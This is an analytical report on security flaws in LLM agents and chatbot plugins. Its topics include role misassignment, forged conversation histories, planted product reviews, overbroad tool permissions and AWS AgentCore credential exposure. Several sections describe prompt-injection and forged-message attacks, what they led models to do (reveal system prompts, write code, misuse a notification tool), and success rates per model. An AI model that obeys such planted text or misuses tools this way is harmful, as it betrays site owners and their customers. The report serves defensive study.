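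Those last figures could suggest that the model is a negligible part of the problem. But OpenClaw's security policy tells operators to assume that planted text can manipulate the model, according to VPN Central's *OpenClaw prompt injection risks can turn AI agents into data exfiltration tools*. Under that policy, prompt injection alone does not qualify as a vulnerability report. It has to cross a boundary such as authentication, sandboxing or the approval of commands. The policy is a sensible way to direct engineers to things they can fix, but it also means that a successful injection gets an advisory only when some other control fails. (OpenClaw's trust page says that nothing is out of scope for its security programme, so people reporting flaws may get mixed messages.)

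A vulnerability database may not record that a model took part in an attack. Shifat and colleagues found no field for a model's involvement in GitHub's advisories, so they had to classify 133 packages by reading their documentation. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) also considers it unclear whether the CVE system is ready to capture AI-related flaws adequately.

So the way vulnerability records are compiled skews them towards flaws in the surrounding software. They would list few model flaws if models were robust, but also if models were easily fooled and nobody filed advisories about it.

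The records also miss some integration mistakes. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) limit the CVE list to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. A company that discovers an overbroad permission in its own assistant can narrow the permission without telling anyone. The shop's three mistakes would probably never appear in any of these studies, nor would mistakes in much of the private software that connects agents to company data.

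Mistakes made during installation are also hard to find in advisories. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) looks for them on Reddit instead. It filters more than 25,000 posts about OpenClaw down to 162 that describe concrete security concerns, and adds 180 issues from the project's GitHub page. One post described an exposed control interface, a disabled sandbox, credentials stored as plain text and too little logging. Each of these can result from how someone set up the program, even if its code has no bugs.

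In posts about security worries, Akhond and colleagues identified 521 instances of weakness across 59 CWE types, concentrated in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. They did not confirm that these weaknesses were exploitable, and people who post about such worries aren't a representative sample of users. Still, the posts suggest that a fuller record would include more mistakes by builders and deployers and more model failures. We can't tell from the existing databases which increase would be larger.

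### Whose code it was

Many of the flaws in these counts were not introduced by application builders in the sense used here. The 50 "agent apps" of Shen and colleagues include frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, whose users are themselves builders. The GitHub advisories also cover LangChain, as well as programs that run models, such as vLLM and Ollama.

A builder who installs a framework with an unsafe function could have read the code, chosen another package or updated sooner, but did not introduce the flaw. Similarly, the most common label in Shifat and colleagues' data, supply chain (44%), refers to weaknesses in the dependencies, plugins and infrastructure that applications rely on. These findings support blaming defaults at least as well as they support blaming builders.

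These records also don't prove that unsafe defaults are to blame. An unsafe default is a setting or design that works as its maker intended but leaves the user exposed. Many of these advisories instead describe plain bugs, which the maker would want to fix no matter who is considered responsible for security. To separate the two, someone would have to read each advisory and determine whether the framework failed to work as intended or was unsafe even when it did.

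Finished products also make it harder to say who counts as a builder. AnythingLLM, a ready-made interface for chatting with models, had 49 flaws, the most of any project in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' collection. Its developers are builders, but a company that installs it unchanged is only a deployer.

One study of ordinary bugs has already designed a count around this distinction. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,268 posts and pieces of code about bugs in agents. For the GitHub part of the data, the team collected projects that used seven popular frameworks and excluded every repository that the frameworks' own developers maintained, which left the code of people building on the frameworks. The study's categories cover faults such as wrong settings, badly formed prompts and output that a parser cannot read, but not security, so it cannot test whether builders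 are the main source of insecurity. A security count with the same exclusion would test that much more directly than any existing count.

### Flaws, severity and harm

A database entry doesn't show how many people a flaw hurt. The CVE Program advises that any public disclosure meeting its criteria should get a record, regardless of severity. An entry may therefore describe a bug that criminals used against thousands of companies or one that only its discoverer ever exploited.

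Severity scores add a little evidence. The usual scale, CVSS, rates from 0 to 10 how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow. The 221 flaws in agent projects averaged 7.89. Code injection was the most common type, with 48 cases, and the most severe on average, at 9.24. Ma and colleagues rated 51.2% of their 41 model-dependent flaws critical, a larger share than in any of their comparison groups. By this measure, attacks that pass through a model matter more than their small number suggests, because they often end in a component that runs code. However, the scores do not measure actual losses.

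The totals also depend heavily on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. OpenClaw had 73 advisories after a coordinated audit in the first half of February 2026, gained another 150 in the rest of that month and reached 470 by mid-April. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports 602 by 15 May. This one project accumulated more entries in three and a half months than Wang, Zhao and colleagues had found for 75 projects over almost two years. OpenClaw may well have been unusually insecure, but it had also become famous within weeks, and Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the later growth partly to more researchers and a more mature process for handling their reports.

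Payment also affects which flaws people look for. Of the 597 candidate flaws that Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined by hand, 397 came from huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. Four projects account for a third of the 529 flaws in their final set. Researchers on such a site have good reason to look for bugs that they can demonstrate and the site will accept, and path traversal (tricking a program into opening files outside the intended folder) makes up 130 of the entries.

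Vulnerability reports have since increased enough to strain the system. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub had issued more than 7,000 CVE numbers so far that year, which GitHub's Madison Ficorilli believed was an annual record for any organization that assigns them. Developers were struggling to keep up with the reports, some of which were completely wrong.

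## Untrusted text given the wrong role

Role misassignment barely appears in vulnerability records, but researchers who inspected running products found it far more often. In the study by Kaya and colleagues, two popular WordPress chatbot plugins each had more than ten CVE entries for ordinary web flaws, but for nearly two years nobody noticed that visitors could forge messages in the chat.

### How text gets into the wrong role

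The simplest way to make the mistake is to paste. A builder writes a system message with a gap for the customer's name, then fills the gap with whatever the customer typed. A customer who types an instruction instead of a name has now added a line to the builder's own instructions. Microsoft's safety advice for its Agent Framework tells developers never to put a user's input in a system message, and the framework gives text without a stated role the user role. That default can't help a builder who joins the two pieces of text first, since the framework then receives a single string. (CodeQL, a tool that scans source code for security flaws, has a rule that flags this mistake.)

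Retrieved text often ends up in the system prompt too. Many assistants search a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and add them to the prompt. LlamaIndex's *Chat Engine* describes a simple component that does this for every message and puts the retrieved text in the system prompt. This is reasonable if the documents are the company's own manuals. But if outsiders can add to the documents, as with the shop's reviews, a builder who uses the component exactly as documented gives untrusted text the wrong role without writing any code to do so.

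Untrusted text can also get the wrong role through conversation history, which is a less obvious route. Most chat windows reach the server through web requests that carry no record of earlier ones, so the application has to store the conversation somewhere. A simple solution is to keep it in the visitor's browser and send it all back with each new question. But visitors control their own browsers, so they can rewrite the assistant's earlier answers or add a system message that the builder never wrote. If the harness doesn't check the history, it passes these changes on to the model.

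Microsoft's security guidance for AG-UI, a protocol that connects chat interfaces to agents, recommends putting a trusted server between the two that accepts only the user's words and assigns the roles itself. *Trusted Message History*, part of the Strands Agents SDK documentation, warns that a forged history can also contain false tool results. In the SDK's Python version, a forged history can even make a tool run without involving the model, so model training would not prevent it.

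Text can gain authority when an agent saves it to a file that is loaded in a later session. Coding agents keep memory files with notes about a project or the user's preferences, and the harness loads these at the start of each session. Some agents can write to the files themselves. If an agent saves a sentence from a web page as a useful note, the sentence first enters the prompt as a tool result but returns in the next session in whatever role the harness gives to memory. This can happen without an obviously faulty line of code. The harness labels the web page correctly, and trusting the user's notes is reasonable, but the harness keeps no record of where each note came from.

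### Seventeen chatbot plugins

Kaya and colleagues looked for these mistakes mainly among small businesses and organisations that install a ready-made chatbot. They chose seven plugins for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and ten that work on any site. They then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of these 17 plugins and found 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. Most of the sites were small, but some belonged to local governments, universities and international airports. The researchers checked 200 of the sites by hand and found a working chatbot on 125. A common problem on the rest was that the owner's OpenAI credit had run out.

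The eight plugins that failed to check the conversation history sent by the browser ran on about 8,000 of these sites. All eight accepted forged assistant messages, and seven also accepted forged system messages. None showed the site's owner any sign of the forgery.

To learn how owners instruct their chatbots, the researchers exploited the flaw on 300 live sites running the most popular plugin. Asking for the system prompt worked on 1% of them, while forging a system message worked on 56%. Counting forged assistant messages too, the team obtained prompts from 219 sites (73%). About three-quarters of these prompts were supplied templates with small changes, and 31% were exact copies, so many owners had written little of their chatbot's prompt.

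The plugins handled website content no better. Fifteen can automatically read the owner's site and supply its text to the chatbot. All 15 collected customer reviews along with the owner's product descriptions without distinguishing them. Seven put this text in the system role, four in the assistant role and three in the user role. Only one used the tool role, through OpenAI's ready-made retrieval tool. A planted review can stay in the chatbot's document store and affect many later visitors, and only two of the 15 plugins let the owner see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

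To find out how many shops this exposes, the researchers picked 100 at random, again all users of the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 showed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked those shops' chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 answered with details from a review. That is 13% of the sample, a figure that applies only to shops using this plugin. It is probably too low even for them, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

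The researchers could only infer, by questioning chatbots, that this plugin puts retrieved text in the system role. If so, these 13 real shops had made almost the same mistake as the imaginary shop with the jacket. The study shows only that the shops were exposed, because the researchers planted nothing on real sites and did not look for past attacks.

Few of these chatbots could have done much damage at the time. The most popular plugin gained tools in February 2025. Two months later, the researchers found 144 chatbots using them, about 2% of the sites with that plugin. Of these, 42 had tools built by the site's developers for jobs such as tracking orders. An attacker could get most of the other chatbots to reveal their instructions, say something embarrassing or do work at the owner's expense, but not to change a record.

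### What the wrong role adds

To measure the effect of the role itself, Kaya and colleagues built a copy of a shop's sales assistant and ran the same attacks with the text in different roles. They tested 11 models:

- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini
- Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4
- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro

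All of these date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates say little about current models. Each model faced every combination ten times.

The attacker tried to extract the system prompt, get the sales assistant to write code, or make it send a message of the attacker's choosing through the company's notification tool. The researchers also tested three versions of the builder's instructions. A basic prompt told the model to act as a sales agent, a hardened prompt also forbade tasks unrelated to that role, and a third version specifically ruled out programming.

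Kaya and colleagues report that attacks requesting unauthorised tasks, such as coding, succeeded 25–100% of the time where role boundaries were broken and 0–25% where they were intact. The OpenAI models give the cleanest comparison, because only OpenAI's interface accepted extra system messages mid-conversation. These five models never wrote the code when the attack came in a user message. When it came in a forged system message, they wrote it in 98% of runs under the basic prompt, 62% under the hardened prompt and 24% under the prompt that ruled out programming.

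All 11 models accepted forged assistant messages. Their average success rates were:

| Attacker's aim | User message, basic prompt | User message, hardened prompt | Forged assistant message, basic prompt | Forged assistant message, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the system prompt | 28% | 0% | 41% | 38% |
| Get program code | 10% | 0% | 59% | 38% |
| Misuse the notification tool | 37% | 38% | 48% | 67% |

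The hardened prompt kept the system prompt secret and prevented unwanted coding when the attack was confined to the user's own message. It helped much less once the attacker could forge the assistant's messages. It did not protect the notification tool in either case, and forged messages made the tool easier to misuse. Kaya and colleagues conclude that each tool's instructions also need hardening. When they had a language model add explicit rules against hijacking to those instructions, attack success rates fell by 40–75%.

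The models differed widely, which the averages do not show. Claude Sonnet 4 never misused the tool when the attack came in a user message, but always did when it came in a forged assistant message. The three Gemini models misused it in nearly every run regardless of the role, so labelling the text with the correct role would not have protected a shop that used them.

In another experiment, the attack came from a comment on a product page rather than from the customer. The attacker wrote the comment to make the assistant search the web for a rival brand and show the customer the results. This worked in 28–41% of runs, depending on the prompt and formatting, when the harness added the page to the system prompt, compared with 6–13% when the page arrived in the tool role.

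Some of the more capable models did worst when the page was in the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted comment in 70% to 90% of runs, compared with at most 10% when the comment was in the tool role. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku never followed it in either place. Kaya and colleagues suggest that better models more reliably follow whatever the system prompt contains. This makes it less likely that better models will make builders' mistakes harmless.

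A smaller test found a similar effect of role. *Where You Inject Matters* (Estévez, 2025), written for the security consultancy NCC Group, measured how often planted text made GPT-4o-mini produce a link containing the contents of the conversation. In 100 runs per role, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when the text was in the system role, 92% in the assistant role and 52% in the user role. The test used one small model, one attack and a system prompt with no security instructions, so the difference between the roles matters more than the exact rates.

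Estévez advised builders to confine untrusted data to the user role and asked model makers to create a separate role for data. The first recommendation is now outdated. Even in that test, about half of the attacks succeeded when the data was in the user role. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment with the planted comment, attacks succeeded about as often in the user role as in the system prompt, at 24–38%. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* now tells builders to put third-party content only in tool results, never in system prompts or ordinary user text, because the company trains Claude to be sceptical of instructions in tool results.

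### The same mistake in large projects

Kaya and colleagues think that many plugin developers don't understand how to use language models securely. This can be at most part of the explanation, because much better-resourced teams have similar problems. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) audited the harnesses of 12 widely used agents, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Their software searched each harness's code for the sources of the text it loads into the prompt, put a random marker in each source, ran the agent and recorded the role in which the marker reached the model.

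They confirmed 282 such places, 15 to 41 in each agent. The harnesses gave the system role to 183 of them (65%), the user role to 60, the tool role to 30 and the assistant role to 9. Of the 282, 97 were configuration files, 79 were add-on components such as skills and tool servers, 68 were memory and instruction files, and 38 were details of the computer's environment or text generated while the agent ran.

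Li and colleagues describe all 282 places as vulnerable, but these may not all be mistakes. A settings file that only the user can edit may well deserve a high role. It becomes dangerous if text from a web page or someone else's add-on can end up in it. The researchers demonstrated problems of this general kind in all 12 agents, though not for all 282 places.

Harnesses also differ in the roles they give to similar text. Codex and Claude Code load a project's memory files as user text, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code load comparable files into the system role. Most harnesses put skill descriptions in the system role, but Claude Code and Qwen Code put them in the user role. Users usually can't find out which role a vendor chose, so Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a list of everything a harness loads and the role it gives each item.

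OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline include mitigations. The plugin makers did less. Of the eight that Kaya and colleagues warned about forged histories, four replied within three days and only one, the maker of the most popular plugin, fixed the flaw. That maker also wrote stricter prompt templates, which now forbid programming. The researchers separately warned two makers about planted reviews, and neither had acted by publication.

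Repairing the history flaw taklittle new technology. Plugin makers can move the conversation to a server, as the maker of the most popular plugin did, or have the plugin digitally sign each genuine message and reject forgeries. Separating reviews from the owner's text is harder because both appear on the same page. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to find the parts of a page where visitors can write. On ten shops' websites, it found the right sections with one false alarm, at a cost of about five cents a page. They have not tested it against attackers who try to disguise their text.

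If the companies that train models to respect roles can give text the wrong role in their own products, teaching small builders the rules is unlikely to be enough. A shop owner who installs a plugin doesn't choose or see the role, and has almost no way to correct it.

### How far correct roles help

Choosing the right role has become more complicated for builders who use Claude. Claude's interface used to accept system instructions only in one field at the top of a request, as AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* confirms for customers of Amazon's cloud. Models that still have this limit reject a system message anywhere else, so a forged one would usually have caused an error. Claude Opus 4.8 and later models accept system messages during the conversation, so a builder who forwards the conversation history a browser sends without checking it could lose this accidental protection.

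Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* warns that outside text placed in a system message gains "operator-level authority". But it also suggests that, on most models, builders use a system message to pass on something the user typed while the agent was working. The message should present the words as the user's, which limits the risk, and a user is generally more trustworthy than a web page. Still, builders who follow this advice move text from a less trusted source into a more trusted role, and the advice comes from the company that trained the model.

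Some risk remains even when the builder assigns roles correctly and makes no other mistakes. In some runs of the planted-comment experiment, the retrieved text was in the tool role and wrapped in tags, and the prompt was hardened. The five OpenAI models and three Anthropic models never followed the comment in 160 of these runs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it in 15 of 20. The attacks were simple, and a persistent attacker would probably have done better against all the models. Ye and colleagues succeeded 60% of the time against leading models by imitating a model's own reasoning inside user messages and tool results. This works because models identify the source of text largely by its style.

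Role training depends on builders labeling text correctly, so a model maker might try training the model to distrust system messages in suspicious places, but it would then ignore some from honest builders. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 already have this problem. Anthropic says that because they are trained against injection through tool results, they may disregard a genuine system message that comes directly after a tool result. It tells builders who use these models to pass on what the user says mid-task in a user message instead.

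## Tools with more access than the task needs

Some models will follow planted text even when the builder labels it correctly, and the damage then depends on what the agent's tools can do. Security engineers limit such damage with an old rule called least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its current task needs. Shifat and colleagues gave the "excessive agency" label to a fifth of their advisories, but most companies' permission settings are private and never appear in an advisory. Auditors have therefore looked at MCP tool servers, many of which are open source.

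### What the builder has to decide

Least privilege for an agent takes several separate decisions, and getting one right doesn't make up for getting another wrong. One is which tools to offer the model. To tell a customer where an order is, the shop's assistant needs only a lookup tool. If the harness never offers the model a refund tool, no planted text can make it issue a refund. Builders who connect a ready-made tool server can easily skip this decision, because they may get a dozen tools when they wanted one.

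Each tool needs its own limits. A lookup that accepts only an order number can do far less than one that accepts any database query. These limits have to be enforced by the tool's code or by the permissions of the database account it uses. A successful injection can override an instruction in the system message never to delete records.

The tool also needs credentials, and the builder has to decide whose they are and how long they last. If a password or key never expires, someone who steals it can keep using it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant an application limited access without handing over a password. When implemented properly, OAuth gives a tool server short-term credentials with a limited scope. But many services don't support OAuth, so many MCP tools ask for long-lived API keys instead. Trail of Bits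 found that even the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took their credentials from command-line arguments or environment variables, which often come from a settings file.

Some actions can also require a person's approval. The shop might let the assistant issue small refunds alone and send larger ones to staff. This only works if approval requests are rare enough that people still read them.

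A set of tools can give an agent too much access even when each tool is reasonable on its own. Rapid7, a security company that measured what live MCP servers expose, warns that chaining tools together can unintentionally widen access. For example, an agent that can both read private files and send email can leak those files, though neither tool could do so alone.

### Whose rights the agent uses

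Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from the personnel database. The payroll office may see everyone's salary, managers may see their own team's, and everyone else only their own. The easiest way to build this is with a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Since this one account serves everyone, including payroll, it needs access to every salary.

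A junior employee asks what the director earns. The model calls the tool, which queries the database through the service account. The database checks whether the service account may read that record. It may, so the database returns the salary, and no component checks the employee's own rights. The builder can tell the model to refuse such questions, but that replaces a database rule with the model's judgement, and the employee can try as often as he likes. This is the confused deputy that David C described, and the employee may not need clever wording to exploit it.

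Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* compares two places to keep the credentials. If they are set on the tool server, they don't vary with the user's job, so the server may have more privileges than a given user should. Passing them through the client is in theory the safest method, if the builder implements it correctly. In AWS's version of this method, the agent works with delegated credentials, and the platform uses them to decide what to allow. In the salary example, the database would receive the junior employee's identity and deny the request.

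Shared accounts also make break-ins harder to investigate. TrendAI points out that an intruder's actions appear to come from the trusted service account, so investigators struggle to trace them to a particular user.

Delegation stops users from exceeding their rights through the agent, but it doesn't stop an outsider from using those rights through it. An office worker can typically open thousands of documents and send mail to anyone. If a planted instruction hijacks an assistant with the same rights, the assistant can leak everything the worker can see, and every permission check will pass. The user's access is therefore an upper limit on what the agent should have, and the task usually needs much less.

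### What the server audits counted

Most of the alarming percentages that security companies have published about MCP servers do not measure excessive access, and some do not measure vulnerabilities.

Endor Labs, which sells tools for checking software dependencies, surveyed 2,614 MCP implementations. According to CloudTweaks (2026), the survey found that 82% handle files in ways that can allow path traversal, 67% call sensitive functions of the kind involved in code injection, and 34% call those involved in command injection. These percentages measure how many implementations use such functions, not how many are vulnerable. A server that saves files has to use file operations, and it is vulnerable to path traversal only if an outsider can influence the file name and the code fails to check it.

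The difference is easily lost when people repeat the numbers. CloudSEK, another security company, gives Endor's first two figures correctly but misstates the third, saying that 34% of implementations are "susceptible to command injection". CloudSEK also reports that BlueRock Security analysed over 7,000 servers and found 36.7% vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to fetch an address that the attacker couldn't reach directly. "Vulnerable" may also be too strong, because a server that fetches whatever address the model supplies might be dangerous inside a company's cloud network but fairly harmless on a laptop.

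Astrix, a company that secures the accounts and keys used by software, analyzed over 5,200 open-source MCP server implementations in *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Of these, 88% need credentials, 53% rely on long-lived static secrets such as API keys, and only 8.5% use OAuth. Astrix also reports that 79% of the API keys reach the server through environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts.

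This is the most relevant of the large audits to least privilege because it bears on how long access lasts, though it provides much less evidence about how broad that access is. A static key can be read-only and limited to one folder, while an OAuth token can cover a whole mailbox. The developers of these servers may not have had a better option, because many services don't support OAuth. So the 53% partly reflects the services that the servers connect to.

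Backslash Security analyzed thousands of public MCP servers and reports that hundreds have weaknesses that could expose private data. One problem was that servers meant for a single computer accepted connections from anyone on the same local network, such as other customers in a café. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of MCP Servers at Risk of RCE and Data Leaks* says the misconfigured servers could also let attackers run commands. Hundreds is a small share of the more than 15,000 servers that existed at the time, but a single exposed server that runs commands can be enough for an attacker to take over a laptop.

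Internet scans have also found open servers. GuidePoint Security probed nearly 62,000 endpoints and found 2,305 open MCP servers at 2,042 addresses, though an artefact of the scan skewed some of the results. CloudSEK describes a separate scan in which the security company Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand. All 119 showed a list of their internal tools without requiring a login, but this doesn't prove that a stranger could use the tools.

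Counts of reported vulnerabilities tend to shrink sharply once someone checks them. getcommit.dev ran a scanner with 14 detection patterns on 19 of the most popular MCP servers and got 862 findings. People reviewed every finding by hand, and most were false positives. The scanner also nearly missed the real vulnerabilities. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to search more than 19,000 open-source server repositories and concluded that 4.1% of the vulnerabilities the AI identified were exploitable.

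Akamai used an AI-supported tool to review roughly 300 official MCP servers, looking at how they authenticate, what their tools can do and how they send commands to the systems behind them. It found vulnerabilities in the servers of three widely used projects (Apache Pinot, Apache Doris and Alibaba's database service), about 1% of the sample. Official servers are probably better than average, and the review covered only communication with those back-end systems, but 1% is still far below 82%.

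Scanners also check for different problems, so their results can't be combined into a single rate. AppSec Santa describes one scanner that checks whether a server changes its tool descriptions between calls, and another that reads configuration files for problems such as a remote server with no authentication. Neither check would reveal that a correctly written tool has more access than the user's task needs.

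Several auditors had a product to promote. Backslash launched a searchable database of servers and an assessment tool along with its findings, and Astrix released a tool for handling secrets. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and companies that sell scanners already have the tools to run an audit. But it gives them a reason to prefer broad definitions and to publish counts before anyone has checked them for false positives.

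More importantly for the argument about builders, none of these percentages measures whether a tool has more access than its task needs. Whoever connects a server to a particular agent has to judge that, not the server's author, because the same file server might be excessive for a chatbot and necessary for a coding agent. The audits show that powerful tools with long-lived keys are common, which we would expect if builders often grant too much access, but they can't show that builders do.

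### How nine percent becomes ninety-two

*State of MCP Security* (Pynt, 2025) examines the risk of combining servers. Pynt, a company that sells API security software, studied 281 popular MCP servers. It found that 72% had a sensitive capability, ranging from basic file operations to control of cloud applications, and 13% accepted input from untrusted sources such as email or web pages. Pynt classed the 9% with both traits as high risk. It put the risk at 36% for a combination of two servers, 52% for three and 92% for ten.

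These numbers look wrong at first. If each server independently has a 9% chance of being high risk, the chance that at least one of *n* servers is high risk is 1 − 0.91ⁿ, or 61% for ten servers.

The gap arises because a set of servers can be dangerous even when no single server is. One server might only read the user's email, and another might run commands but take no outside input. Neither counts towards the 9% because neither has both traits, but an agent connected to both can read an email from an attacker and then run a command. A correct calculation has to count every set that includes both traits, even if they are on different servers.

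Pynt's researcher Golan Yosef did not disclose the formula, as *MCP Poses Security Risks* notes, but it is possible to work one out that fits. Suppose the three percentages describe separate groups, so that 72% of servers have only a sensitive capability, 13% have only untrusted input, 9% have both and the remaining 6% have neither. Now pick *n* servers at random. The chance that none of them accepts untrusted input is 0.78ⁿ, since 72% + 6% = 78%. The chance that none has a sensitive capability is 0.19ⁿ, since 13% + 6% = 19%. Subtracting both from 1 removes the sets with neither trait twice, so we have to add those back once, and they have probability 0.06ⁿ. The chance that the set has both traits is therefore

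1 − 0.78ⁿ − 0.19ⁿ + 0.06ⁿ

With ten servers, 0.78ⁿ is about 0.083 and the other two terms are almost zero, which leaves 92%. The formula also matches Pynt's other published figures, including the 71% that *MCP Poses Security Risks* gives for five servers.

However, Pynt says that the 9% "combined both above traits", which would normally mean that the 72% and the 13% already include those servers. On that reading, 24% of servers have neither trait, the formula becomes 1 − 0.87ⁿ − 0.28ⁿ + 0.24ⁿ, and the risk rises more slowly.

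| Servers | At least one high-risk server | Both traits in the set, if the 9% is included in the 72% and 13% | Pynt's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 17% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 25% | 33% | 52% |
| 5 | 38% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 75% | 92% |

Either Pynt's descriptions of the groups are imprecise, and the true totals are 81% with a sensitive capability and 22% with untrusted input, or its figures for combinations are too high. In both cases, the risk grows quickly as servers are added, and ten servers chosen at random will usually include both a sensitive capability and untrusted input.

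These figures give the chance that a random set of servers contains both traits, not the chance of being attacked. VentureBeat nevertheless reported that ten servers create "a 92% probability of exploitation", and Pynt also wrote of exploitation risk in its own press release. For an attack to happen, someone also has to send the malicious text, the model has to follow it, and the application has to allow the resulting action. Pynt did show that such attacks can work. In one case, a crafted email reached an agent through a mail server and led it to run code through another server. Real users also don't pick servers at random, so the share of actual installations with both traits could be higher or lower.

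The combination figures are still more useful than the single-server ones because they show why checking each tool separately isn't enough. The mail reader and the command runner could each pass a careful review, and the problem arises only when someone connects both to one agent. If that person is an ordinary user adding servers one at a time, they have probably never seen a warning about it. Pynt recommends enabling only the servers in active use, isolating those with high privileges and requiring the user to confirm every call.

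### A coding error and a broad default at AWS

The platform an agent runs on can also affect how much access it has. In 2026, security researchers reported two problems with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running agents, and AWS responded quite differently to each.

BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, published one of them on 28 September. It involved the Code Interpreter, a sandbox where an agent can run code, and a function in AWS's SDK that installs extra software packages there. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the function built its installation command from the package name without checking the name strictly enough. An attacker who could influence the name could run commands inside the sandbox. If the customer had also given the sandbox an execution role (a set of permissions for using other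 AWS services), the attacker could read the role's temporary credentials.

The package name could come from a user, from untrusted content the agent had processed, or from a file in someone else's code, so the attack could succeed without a model following any planted instruction. The sandbox stayed isolated, so an attacker's reach beyond it depended on the attached AWS role. If no role was attached, there were no AWS credentials to steal. An attacker who took the credentials of a broad role could move on to other services, and that activity might look legitimate in AWS's logs.

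In a June security bulletin, *CVE-2026-12530* (2026), AWS told customers to upgrade to a version with a stricter check. Smith (2026) recounts in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that Sergio Garcia, who had found the flaw, got around that check too. AWS announced another fix in July. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advised customers who couldn't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function.

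AWS wrote the faulty function, so the flaw was not a builder's coding mistake, and builders who used the function as intended had little reason to expect it. But they chose whether to attach a role and which permissions to give it. BeyondTrust advises attaching no role when the code doesn't need AWS access, and a narrow one when it does. The flaw would have done little damage to a builder who had already done this, even before anyone knew about it. The best argument for least privilege is that it limits the damage from both SDK bugs and model errors.

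The other problem was that AgentCore's default role was too broad. On 8 October, researchers at Zenity Labs described how someone who could chat with a single public agent on AgentCore had been able to obtain that agent's AWS credentials with one message. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that, because of the broad role, these credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including their source code, private conversations, memory and stored API keys.

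Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also criticised AWS's starter toolkit, which automatically creates an execution role for each new agent. A builder who accepts such a broad role makes the overbroad-permissions mistake without writing or choosing any permission. The builder could inspect the role and narrow it, but builders use a starter toolkit partly to avoid that work.

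According to Zenity, AWS made the initial theft of credentials harder in February and narrowed the default role sometime between June and the end of September. Cornelißen writes that AWS does not consider the default role a vulnerability. The coding error in the installation function received two CVE numbers, each with a severity of 7.3 out of 10. A count of CVE entries would include the coding error but could easily omit the default role, even though the role exposed every agent in an account and the coding error exposed only what a customer's role allowed.

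AWS went further in early December, when it previewed a feature that gives each agent its own identity, according to 林 (2026), *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. Companies had often let several programs share one role, so a break-in at one put the rest at risk. One type of the new credentials lasts at most an hour, and the other lasts between one and twelve hours. Separate identities should make it harder for an attacker to move from one agent to the next and easier to see which agent did what. But they don't limit how much each agent may do, and an hour is plenty of time for an automated attack.

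### What narrow access costs

Builders grant broad access partly out of carelessness and partly because an agent with narrow permissions fails when a task needs something nobody foresaw. For example, in its June bulletin on the package flaw, AWS told customers who couldn't upgrade at once to allow only a fixed list of approved packages. This is safe, but an agent that analyses unfamiliar data may need a package that isn't on the list, and the function was meant to let the agent install what it needs.

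Pynt's figures give a rough idea of how much a company would restrict its agents by forbidding any agent to combine untrusted input with a sensitive capability. With one server per agent, the rule would block only 9% of the servers in Pynt's sample. With three servers chosen at random, it would block between 33% and 52% of the combinations, depending on how we read Pynt's groups, and with ten it would block at least 75%. People want agents for many of those combinations. An assistant that reads incoming email and updates a calendar breaks the rule, if changing a calendar counts as sensitive. These percentages don't measure how many tasks would fail, because a company could often divide the work between two agents or ask the user to confirm one step.

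Restricting access also reduces some products' usefulness far more than others'. The shop's order lookup loses almost none, because with a read-only account limited to the signed-in customer, it can answer every question about that customer's orders as well as it could with full access. Setting up that account takes the builder perhaps an hour. The personnel assistant also loses almost none, because employees have no legitimate use for the access that delegation removes. Lost usefulness is therefore a weak excuse for giving products like these more access than they need.

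The case for granting broad access is much stronger for a general coding agent or a personal assistant. A builder can start such an agent with read-only access and let it request more for a limited time, but that again relies on users who tire of reading requests. Blaming builders for overbroad permissions is well founded for single-purpose agents, but even a careful builder of a general-purpose agent has to choose between one that often stops to ask and one that can do serious damage when something fools it.

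## Model output used without checks or encoding

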